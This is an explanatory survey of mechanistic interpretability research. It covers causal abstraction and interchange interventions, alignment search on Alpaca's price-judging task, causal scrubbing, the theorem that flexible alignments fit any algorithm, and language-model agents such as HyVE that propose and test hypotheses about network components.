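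Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a single network at two points in its training. The network was trained to copy strings in which each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs only once. At the earlier point, it looked for the current token and the one before it with two separate select operations and added their scores. By the end of training, its neurons combined the last three tokens into one variable, which it used for the search. Accuracy was practically the same at both points.

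Choosing by match accuracy alone would select the wrong program here. The later version's program matches the later network on 91 percent of inputs. The earlier version's program and the later network each copy 99 percent of strings correctly, so they must agree on about 98 percent. The later version's program is still preferable because the researchers derived it from the later network's weights and cut only connections that the network could do without.

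Swapping activations would test this link to the network's interior more directly. Huang and colleagues' interventions remove connections and check that the output stays the same, but the copying program also predicts how the output would change after a swap. In the example with 7, 3, 5, suppose someone swapped the first layer's records of the previous token at positions 2 and 3. The position containing 5 would then have 7 recorded as its previous token. After the first 7, the program would output 5, then reach the separator and stop, so the network should output 7, 5 and the end marker. If it still output 7, 3, 5, it would not be using those records to copy the string, even though the program matched its normal outputs.

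## Causal models matched to parts of a network

A decompiled program implies what should happen when activations are swapped, but people can accept the program without checking this. The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, requires testing such interventions. It holds that a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm's causal model, once aligned with parts of the network, responds to interventions in the same way as the network.

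### When a causal model fits a network

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the output is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

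They also design a small network that does this task with four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄. Two of its neurons compute

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

Both neurons' activations are zero if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The alignment matches B₁ to the two neurons together, with B₁ = 1 if their activations are equal and B₁ = 0 otherwise. Another two neurons represent B₂ in the same way.

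An alignment therefore gives each variable *X* a place in the network, π_X, and a rule τ for translating what happens in the network into values in the causal model. Let II(*M*, *s*, *V*)(*b*) be the result of running *M* on the base input *b* after giving *V* the value it had on the source input *s*. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, write the condition for a good fit as

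τ( II(network, *s*, π_X)(*b*) ) = II(causal model, τ(*s*), *X*)( τ(*b*) )

The experimenter either swaps activations in the network and then translates the result (left), or translates the inputs first and then swaps the variable in the causal model (right). Both procedures must give the same answer.

In the base (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source (1,0,0,0), the first pair doesn't match, so swapping in the source's value of B₁ changes it from 1 to 0. B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so the causal model outputs "yes". The experimenter then copies the activations of the network's first two neurons, which are 1 and 0 on the source, into its run on the base, and the network must output "yes" too.

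As with the adder, a program alone wouldn't specify where in the network to find B₁. The alignment does, and it also adds many predictions. If each of the four numbers is 0 or 1, there are only 16 ordinary inputs, but there are 256 swaps of B₁, 256 of B₂, and 4,096 ways to swap both at once from separate sources. The causal model can still leave out details, such as the network's next row of neurons, as long as it correctly predicts the result of every swap.

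### Finding a variable that many neurons share

Trained networks rarely represent each variable in its own set of neurons. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the matching task, they couldn't find separate sets of neurons for B₁ and B₂. They found both variables after rotating the activation space, much as a rotation recovers *a* and *b* from two neurons that mix them at an angle of 20 degrees.

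In that two-neuron case, suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 on the base, while *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 on the source. Swapping only the first neuron would give about 0.44 for *a* and −0.20 for *b*, which match neither input. If the experimenter first rotates both activations so that *a* and *b* each have their own coordinate, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, then *a* becomes 0 and *b* stays at 0.

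Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by training. The researcher chooses a causal model, a place in the network and the number *k* of dimensions that a variable may occupy. If *R* is the rotation and *h_b* and *h_s* are the activations on the base and the source, the swapped activation is

*R*⁻¹(the first *k* entries of *Rh_s*, followed by the remaining entries of *Rh_b*)

After the swap, the network finishes its computation. Training then adjusts *R* to make the output that the causal model predicts more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. Choosing *k*, the number of entries to swap, could in principle require 1,024 separate searches for a vector with 1,024 entries. *Boundless* distributed alignment search instead learns *k* along with *R*, starting with a soft boundary between swapped and unswapped entries and gradually sharpening it.

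### Four hypotheses about how Alpaca judged a price

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced the boundless version in *Interpretability at Scale* and used it on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. In 2023, that was far larger than the networks researchers had analyzed this way before. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer yes only if an item's price fell between a lower and an upper bound, followed by the price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside these limits. Even within them, it was right only 85 percent of the time.

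All four causal models solve the task perfectly, so only swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base input has an amount of 6.00 dollars and bounds of 2.00 and 7.00, so the answer is "yes", and the source input has an amount of 3.00 dollars and bounds of 4.00 and 9.00.

| Causal model | What the swap carries over | Predicted answer | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
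| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | no | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same check, or whether the price is below the upper bound | no, or yes | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point between the bounds | yes | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds as one interval | yes | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The source price is below its lower bound, so carrying over the result of that check should change the answer to "no". If Alpaca instead used the midpoint, the swap would bring in 6.50. The base price of 6.00 is only 0.50 away, well within half the width of the base interval, so the answer should stay "yes". It should also stay "yes" if the swap carried over the whole source interval, since 6.00 lies between 4.00 and 9.00.

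The two models with boundary checks scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The other two scored only 0.10 to 0.12 above a random rotation, and Wu and colleagues rejected them. The checks appeared most clearly around layer 10 of 32, just after the price in the prompt. Alpaca seemed to copy the results to the last position of the prompt before answering. Each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the activation vector.

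The experiment doesn't rule out either of the two successful models, and both can describe the same network. A network that checks both bounds also fits the left-boundary model, because that model doesn't specify how the network handles the upper bound. The two-boundary model's lower score may only mean that two variables are harder to align than one.

The rejections are less secure than the successes because, as the researchers acknowledge, a failed search doesn't prove that the variable is missing. They also searched only seven of the layers, and only from the first digit of the price onwards. Alpaca could have represented the interval earlier, at the words that state the bounds, and then used it to carry out the two checks. So the low scores are evidence against an interval or a mid-point only at the places they searched.

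The successful alignments also worked on prompts that were not used in the search. The researchers aligned the left-boundary model using bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, kept the alignment fixed, and changed the bounds to 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after. For the model with both boundaries, accuracy was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, this model still correctly predicted the results of up to 71 percent of swaps, which suggests that Alpaca made the same checks on those prompts and only narrowly missed the right answer.

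As a control, the researchers ran the search on the first layer of an untrained network with the same design. It found alignments with up to 69 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for always giving the most common answer. It also found a direction that made the network output "dog" and "give". But in every case, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers changed the prompts as described above.

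### What an accuracy of 78 percent can mean

A score of about 0.70 is hard to interpret because the hypothesis may be slightly wrong on all inputs or completely wrong on some. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs into groups within which nearly every swap works.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the logical formula "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", in which each letter stands for a statement about whether two tokens are equal. One location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78 percent. When they sorted the inputs, "*p* and *q*" was false for most of those in the largest consistent group. On these inputs the answer is the same as *r*, so a location that holds only *r* looks as if it holds the answer.

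The score fits this explanation. Suppose a location holds exactly *r*, and each statement is true half the time. If *r* is true on the source, the predicted and actual answers agree. If *r* is false, they agree only when "*p* and *q*" has the same value on both inputs, which happens 62.5 percent of the time. A hypothesis that is wrong about what the location holds would therefore have an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 percent.

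The failures also helped Li and colleagues improve their hypothesis. They had started with a causal model that contained only the final answer. They then added "*p* and *q*" as a separate variable, found a location for it and sorted the inputs again, which led them to *p*. However, they already knew the formula for this toy task, and recognizing what the inputs in a group have in common will be harder in a task that nobody fully understands.

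### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed causal scrubbing, an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2022). In this formalism, a hypothesis amounts to a claim about which activations an experimenter can replace without affecting the network's behaviour.

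One of the studied networks judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has the same number of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it has opened. A possible hypothesis is that one attention head matters only because it checks whether the two counts are equal, and another only because it checks whether any bracket closes too early.

To test this on "(())", the experimenter replaces the first head's activation with the one it had on a random string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". The second head's activation comes from a random string in which no bracket closes too early, such as "(((". All parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can get their activations from any string. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced", even though neither replacement string is balanced.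 If the first head also responds to the order of the brackets, its activation from "))((" will reflect the wrong order, and the answer may change.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the network's average error:

(*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_normal)

*L*_random is the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. If the loss is 0.10 normally, 0.25 after scrubbing and 0.70 with shuffled answers, the hypothesis recovers 75 percent.

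Unlike an interchange intervention, scrubbing keeps each variable's value the same, replaces everything else and tests whether the output stays the same. This makes it a stricter test of what a hypothesis leaves out. The left-boundary model of Alpaca passed the interchange interventions because the rest of the network still processed the upper bound as usual. A hypothesis that treated the upper bound as irrelevant would fail under scrubbing, because the replacements would destroy the information about it.

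A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis permits many replacements.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

A causal model with a fixed alignment rules out a great deal. But researchers usually specify only the causal model and search for an alignment, so they test the claim that some alignment exists. How much this claim rules out depends on which alignments they allow.

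Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if an alignment can use any reversible function instead of only a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all possible texts.
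- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second one, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail because some language models have tokens they can never output, but this seems rare in practice.

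The proof puts the algorithm into the alignment. Since each input has its own activation, a reversible function can recode the activation on input 17 as the list (17, 17, 17) and the activation on input 42 as (42, 42, 42). Each entry then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute B₁ or any other variable. Without a swap, reversing the function restores the original activation, so the network still answers correctly.

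Suppose the experimenter replaces the first entry with the one from input 42 and leaves the rest, which gives (42, 17, 17). No ordinary input has this code, so the function's designer can choose which activation it turns back into. From the code, the designer can tell that the source was 42 and the base was 17. The causal model specifies an answer for that swap, so the designer picks an activation that makes the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees that one exists, and because activations vary continuously, there are always enough unused ones nearby.

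If the designer does this for every combination, interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent. If a rival causal model requires the opposite answer for (42, 17, 17), another function can produce it just as easily. The alignment is in effect a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only outputs them.

Sutter and colleagues were able to train such alignments in practice, using reversible neural networks as the alignment functions. On the matching task, they aligned a small untrained network with the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ at over 80 percent accuracy.

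They also tested Pythia language models on texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something "to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Their causal model has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With the reversible networks, the causal model reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learn the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. The test only compares the scores of the two names, so an alignment can succeed even if the network doesn't produce sensible text.

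The most telling experiment involved networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm computes

(pair 1 matches and pair 2 matches) or (pair 2 matches and pair 3 matches)

and the other computes

pair 2 matches and (pair 1 matches or pair 3 matches)

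The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to use each one. With linear alignments, the correct algorithm fitted each network perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. When the alignments were reversible networks instead, these differences almost disappeared.

Some alignments were hard to find even though the theorem guarantees they exist. A third algorithm for the matching task, which just copies the first object to an intermediate variable, scored about 50 percent with every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect their reversible network was too small.

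### Which alignments should count

The theorem concerns only whether an alignment exists, not whether it works on inputs that the search never used, as Sutter and colleagues note. In one experiment, they used different names for finding the alignment and for testing it. For the untrained Pythia model, their method found no alignment that worked on the new names. For the trained model, the alignment found with the reversible network was still perfect, and a linear alignment was reasonably good. This matches the control in the Alpaca study, where the alignments for an untrained network also failed on new prompts.

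Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They grant that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, because the alignment would let someone control the network according to the algorithm. However, they hold that such a claim, though true, may explain very little.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the matching task with two cells. One cell records whether the first pair matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit compares the second pair separately, but B₂ can be defined as "the two cells agree", which is true exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit therefore technically implements the two-step algorithm. To set B₁ by hand, however, an experimenter would have to fix the first cell and also rewrite the second cell's rule. Many people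 would deny that this circuit uses the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

On their account, a good explanation helps people predict what a system will do in situations they haven't observed. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by computing B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. An alignment based on parts that the network itself uses gives reason to expect this kind of generalization, but one that has little to do with how the network works does not. This is one argument for linear alignments.

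Restricting alignments to linear ones can hide real structure. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a form that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that is stored non-linearly, but they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because unrestricted alignments find every variable everywhere, while linear ones may miss some.

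The reply therefore shows that to make a formal hypothesis falsifiable, a researcher also has to specify the kind of alignment allowed and the new inputs on which it must keep working. Once a search has fixed the alignment, the hypothesis predicts a single result for each further pair of inputs, so any of those pairs can count against it. The tests with new bounds and new answer words were therefore at least as important to the Alpaca study as the high scores.

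Linear alignments can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, writing "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but, like the idle cell in the adder, has no effect on the output.

A rotation by 45 degrees can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If the base is a sentence about a man and the source is the same sentence about a woman, swapping the combined coordinate changes the value along the verb direction by 1, half the difference between the two gender values. If that is enough to change the verb, the model writes "are" after "the man". The rotation alone creates this apparent effect of the subject's gender on the verb's number.

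Ordinary outputs would show that this hypothesis is false, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But real models may contain similar combinations that are harder to notice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear alignments slightly more flexible than rotations and report finding such parasite features in pretrained models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

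The same worry applies to Alpaca. One direction might record whether the price is above the lower bound without affecting the answer, while another pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No". A rotation could combine the two and produce a high score. The alignment also succeeds when the answers are "True" and "False", which makes this less likely if the second direction affects only particular words, but not if it represents agreement in general.

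### Who supplies the variables

A person has to think of a variable before a search can find a place for it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. With the early methods, researchers also had to decide which alignments to test, and Stanford AI Lab lists this as a clear limitation because they could miss the real structure by testing the wrong ones. Learned rotations remove much of that work, but researchers still need a causal model to start from. The Alpaca study, for example, could compare only the four models that its researchers thought of.

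A causal model also needs a definite value for each variable on each input. Everyone agrees that 6.00 is more than 2.00, but people often disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic. A researcher could still define a variable that is 1 for sarcastic remarks and 0 otherwise, and have someone label the source texts. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and the variable alone decided the output, even a correct hypothesis would score only about 90 percent. If a language model assigned the labels, the predictions would depend on a reader's judgment, as they do for a free-text explanation.

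The causal model must also specify what the network will do when the variable changes. This is easy when the variable is a price, because the network can only answer "yes" or "no". The audit of GPT-4's neuron descriptions kept it easy by using tasks with a clear answer after each swap, such as naming the next day. Specifying the behavior would be much harder for the claim that Claude suspected it was being tested. Someone would have to decide what values suspicion can take, which prompts produce each value, and how each value should affect Claude's reply.

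## AI agents that state hypotheses in words and test them with code

Researchers have begun to use AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results, to propose and test hypotheses. The agent states a hypothesis in English, writes a program that tests it on the network, and revises the hypothesis if it fails the test. The program only carries out the experiment, unlike the Python functions for attention heads, which were themselves the hypotheses.

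*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this approach on more than 2,000 artificial functions. The agent chose inputs, looked at the outputs and described the function. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. For example, one function responded to words about road transport, returning 0.98 for "car", 0.0004 for "boat" and 0.13 for "train". The agent concluded that it responds to "ground transportation vehicles", but the low value for "train" contradicted this description, since trains also travel on the ground.

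For functions that alter strings, the agent gave both an English description and Python code. GPT-4's English descriptions succeeded 82 percent of the time and its code 23 percent, but the code faced a harder test. The code had to reproduce the function's outputs exactly, while the English only had to let another language model pick the correct input-output pair out of three, which guessing would achieve a third of the time. Suppose a function moves the last letter of a word one step along the alphabet and then reverses the word, turning "apple" into "flppa". "Reverses the word and changes a letter" is probably enough to pick the right pair, but not to write the code. Schwettmann and colleagues also attribute the gap to the more forgiving test for English, so the gap doesn't show that English describes these functions better.

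*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a second forerunner, MAIA, which studied neurons in real image networks. MAIA could generate and edit test images, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's activations about as well as human experts' descriptions did. Because MAIA changed only the images and not the network's activations, it tested what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. It also needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from too few examples.

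### One component through the loop

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that intervenes inside the network. The agent starts from a circuit, here a list of the components that matter for a task, and explains one component at a time.

HyVE first records the component's activations without changing anything. It then writes a hypothesis in English about what the component computes, at which positions, and what this contributes to later components. It writes a plan that names an intervention and the result expected if the hypothesis is true, turns the plan into code, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" when the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it writes another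 hypothesis, up to three per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

One small transformer outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its circuit consists of the first layer of neurons and one attention head in the second layer. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the neurons first. Their activation vector for "x" was about 2.65 away from the vectors for other tokens, which were 0.04 to 0.07 from each other. HyVE hypothesized that the layer detects whether a token is "x" and passes on the same signal at every position.

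The English statement is still ambiguous in the same way as "holds" was in the adder, since the signal could be there without the network using it. The plan turns the claim into a definite prediction. It replaces the layer's activation at an "x" with its activation at another token, and also does the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then behave as if the token itself had changed. For c, x, a, removing the signal at the second position should give 0, 0, 0, and adding it at the first should give 1, 1, 2/3. HyVE measured effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is the full predicted change.

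The plan in effect turns the sentence into a small causal model with one yes-or-no variable per position, located in the layer of neurons. But it tests only the parts of the sentence that the swap can affect. A test of whether the signal is the same at every position has to take the replacement from a different position, because a swap between matching positions would succeed even if the signal varied by position.

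HyVE was less successful with the attention head. It correctly said that the head combines the signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends more to positions with an "x". In the program behind this network, the head attends equally to every position and averages the signals. For c, x, a, the average is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If the "x" had twice the weight of each other token, the average would be 2/4, which is wrong.

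HyVE planned to replace the head's output with an average and check whether the damage varied with the running fraction. This test could show that the head matters for the fraction, but it couldn't reveal the mistake about attention. Looking at the attention weights for a single input could have revealed it.

### Networks trained to follow a known program

Khan and colleagues could recognize this mistake because they knew the program. Their networks come from Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, who wanted realistic networks with known circuits. Compiled RASP programs have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled networks as templates. They assigned each component of a compiled network to a component of a new transformer and trained the new one to meet three conditions:

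- It gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
- It responds to interchange interventions on the assigned components in the same way as the compiled network.
- Its output stays right when someone swaps the activation of any unassigned component.

Without the third condition, a network could pass every swap test on its assigned components even if other components also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed every held-out test of the second and third conditions. They fixed the alignment before training, so nobody had to search for one. This avoids the problem that a flexible enough alignment can fit any algorithm.

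Their guarantee covers what each component outputs, but not how it computes that output. The retrained head must output the running fraction, but it could do so with a different attention pattern from the program's. The claim about equal attention is therefore certain only for the program and must be checked separately in the trained network.

Gupta and colleagues noted that InterpBench isn't suited to evaluating natural-language descriptions. Khan and colleagues adapted it by tracing each component to its line in the program and writing a reference description for it. They also gave each component one of five role tags. Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components:

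| Role tag | What the component does | Kind of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms a value at each position | layer of neurons | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more signals | layer of neurons | 33 |
| Indicator | detects a property of the current token | layer of neurons | 15 |
| Aggregator | summarizes several positions, for example as a count | attention head | 32 |
| Router | moves a token from one position to another | attention head | 11 |

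### Why the scores aren't comparable

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. It saw the list of tags only after it had finished testing its hypotheses.

| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tag | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Free-text description | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Naming the whole task | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
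| Code that ran without an error | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Tags are easier to guess than descriptions, so HyVE's higher best score on tags (0.79, against 0.59 for descriptions) doesn't show that it is better at formal labels than at English. Always answering "mapper" for a layer of neurons and "aggregator" for an attention head would be right for 104 of the 163 components, a score of 0.64. Qwen barely beat that, and Claude's 0.79 is only about 40 percent of the way from 0.64 to a perfect score. Descriptions have to fit the particular task, so no similar shortcut works for them.

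The grading also differs, because a tag is either right or wrong, while each description was rated wrong, partly correct or correct. Two language models rated each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower rating. An average of 0.59 could therefore mean that 59 percent of the descriptions were fully correct, or that most were half right. The tag "aggregator" for the running-fraction head would get full marks. HyVE's description of the head was more specific, so it had more chances to be wrong, and it got half marks because it made an additional claim that was false.

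The score for naming the task provides even less evidence about mechanisms. HyVE saw examples of inputs and outputs and was instructed to trust them over its own findings if they conflicted, so it could name the task without understanding any component. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's prescribed steps. Claude Code named the task exactly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the network in four.

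### Incomplete plans and broken code

Khan and colleagues also used 17 components to look for the step where HyVE went wrong. With the three stronger models, nearly every hypothesis followed from what HyVE had observed, and the average rating was 1.94 out of 2. The plans scored lower, averaging 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen, although the two human raters often disagreed about which plans were sound.

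For a network that marks spam keywords, HyVE hypothesized that a layer of neurons detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to test this by switching off one neuron and checking whether performance dropped. The layer actually checks each token separately, but that hypothesis also predicts a drop, as does almost any hypothesis about an important component. Such an experiment can therefore support HyVE's hypothesis without testing whether the layer combines information from earlier tokens.

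Good plans often failed because the code written to carry them out had errors. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error, so it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Typical mistakes were arrays of the wrong shape and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of each text. An error message makes the failure obvious, but an incomplete plan can return "support" with no sign that anything is wrong. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible so that people can review them.

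### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark networks are small and artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, using prompts of the form "A+B+C=". No program specifies the true roles of these components, so the researchers determined them with their own interventions. Three human raters judged the agents' descriptions by majority vote. Claude got eight components right and two partly right; GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong; and Gemini got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

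HyVE hypothesized that one head brings the second number to the end of the prompt. If so, switching the head off for a prompt A + B + C should produce wrong answers near A + C, or about 25 for 20 + 30 + 5. Accuracy fell sharply with the head off and recovered when its activation was restored.

The first hypothesis about another head was that it is the main route for the third number, but switching it off did no harm. HyVE then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are switched off, and this hypothesis passed its test. The researchers measured 41 percent accuracy with those two heads off and 12 percent with all three off. The description "This head carries the third number" fits both hypotheses, so the intervention was needed to show which one was right.

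Gemini's mistakes came mostly from treating information encoded in a component as evidence that the model depends on that component. For example, the logit lens, a tool that treats a component's output as if it were the model's final prediction, ranked the correct sum among the top five answers for 57 percent of prompts when applied to the last layer of neurons. But switching that layer off lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent. Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark, but that ranking did not hold for Llama, where the sample was small, with ten components from one circuit.

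### Does testing improve on a first guess?

When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step and kept each first hypothesis, the description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini. It fell by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Testing helped the agents that could run their tests reliably, but the first hypotheses accounted for most of the score.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 described circuit components about as well in a single pass, using a fixed set of experimental results, as it did when working as an agent. Human experts had already explained the circuits, which came from six tasks. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions for the same circuit each new description matched, and neither approach consistently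 matched the experts.

This scoring may be too lenient to reveal a difference. Each circuit has only two to seven expert descriptions, so a rough description can match the right one, as in FIND. Haklay and colleagues also point out that the scoring gives no credit for good experiments, which the agent can run and the single pass can't. For example, to test whether a head that seemed to find the recipient of a gift also works for companies, the agent wrote a sentence in which a company sends a client a proposal.

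The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop to describe features. It writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 that shouldn't, and revises its description up to four times. The descriptions are ranked on seven measures, several of them based on a language model's judgement. Intervening on the feature is optional and doesn't affect the ranking.

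Each feature's original description was ranked against four revised ones, so a revised description would come first 80 percent of the time if all five were equally good. A revised description ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count this as a consistent improvement, but only the Claude 4 Sonnet result is above 80 percent. Individual revisions can still be valuable. The original description of one feature mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, and the revisions added that the feature responds to informal French.

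### Published answers in the agent's memory

An agent can also match the experts because its language model was trained on their papers. One of the six tasks in Haklay and colleagues' comparison is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2's circuit for this task is among the best known in the field. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit, it listed the heads by number and explained what each group does, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

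The work of the agent, Claude, gave little sign that it was recalling the published result. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On a different task, about which object is in which box, it said it didn't know the published circuit. Given a single example sentence, it then guessed a mechanism much like the published one. Agreement with experts can therefore come from memory or from an informed guess.

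To find out whether Claude used the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. For a noise level α between 0 and 1, the agent received

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had relied only on memory, the noise shouldn't have affected its accuracy, so it must have used the results to some extent. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been relying on memory or recognizing the real pattern despite the noise.

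Khan and colleagues left this well-known circuit out of their benchmark for the same reason. Networks built from obscure programs reduce the risk but don't remove it. The running-fraction program, for instance, had already been published as an example, so a model might recognize the task and recall its two steps.

### Turning an expert's label into a count

Comparing an agent with experts also assumes that the experts are right. In the language model Pythia-160M, experts had called one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues therefore tested the label by counting how often the head gave the previous token the most attention, and found that it did so in only 42 percent of cases on 150 examples of general text.

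The label didn't specify how often the head attends most to the previous token. If it means always, or more than half the time, it is false on this text. It could still be true if it means more often than chance, because a head that picked positions at random in a long text would choose the previous token far less than 42 percent of the time. The label also didn't specify the inputs. The experts had studied sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the head may behave more regularly there. The English hypothesis about the adder also specified neither a number nor the inputs.

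Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the boxes task, where experts had labelled 40 heads of a LLaMA model as "value fetchers" that find the correct object and copy it. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples. One head did so in 17 percent of examples, and its output pointed to a wrong object in 66 percent. The label may still fit the group, since the heads' outputs are added together, but it describes many of the individual heads poorly.

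### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's wording. If two heads have the same function, then exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers first exchange the weights that determine where each head attends and measure the change, then do the same with the weights that determine what each head copies. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

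½ (√JSD_attend + √JSD_copy)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved. It is zero if they haven't changed.

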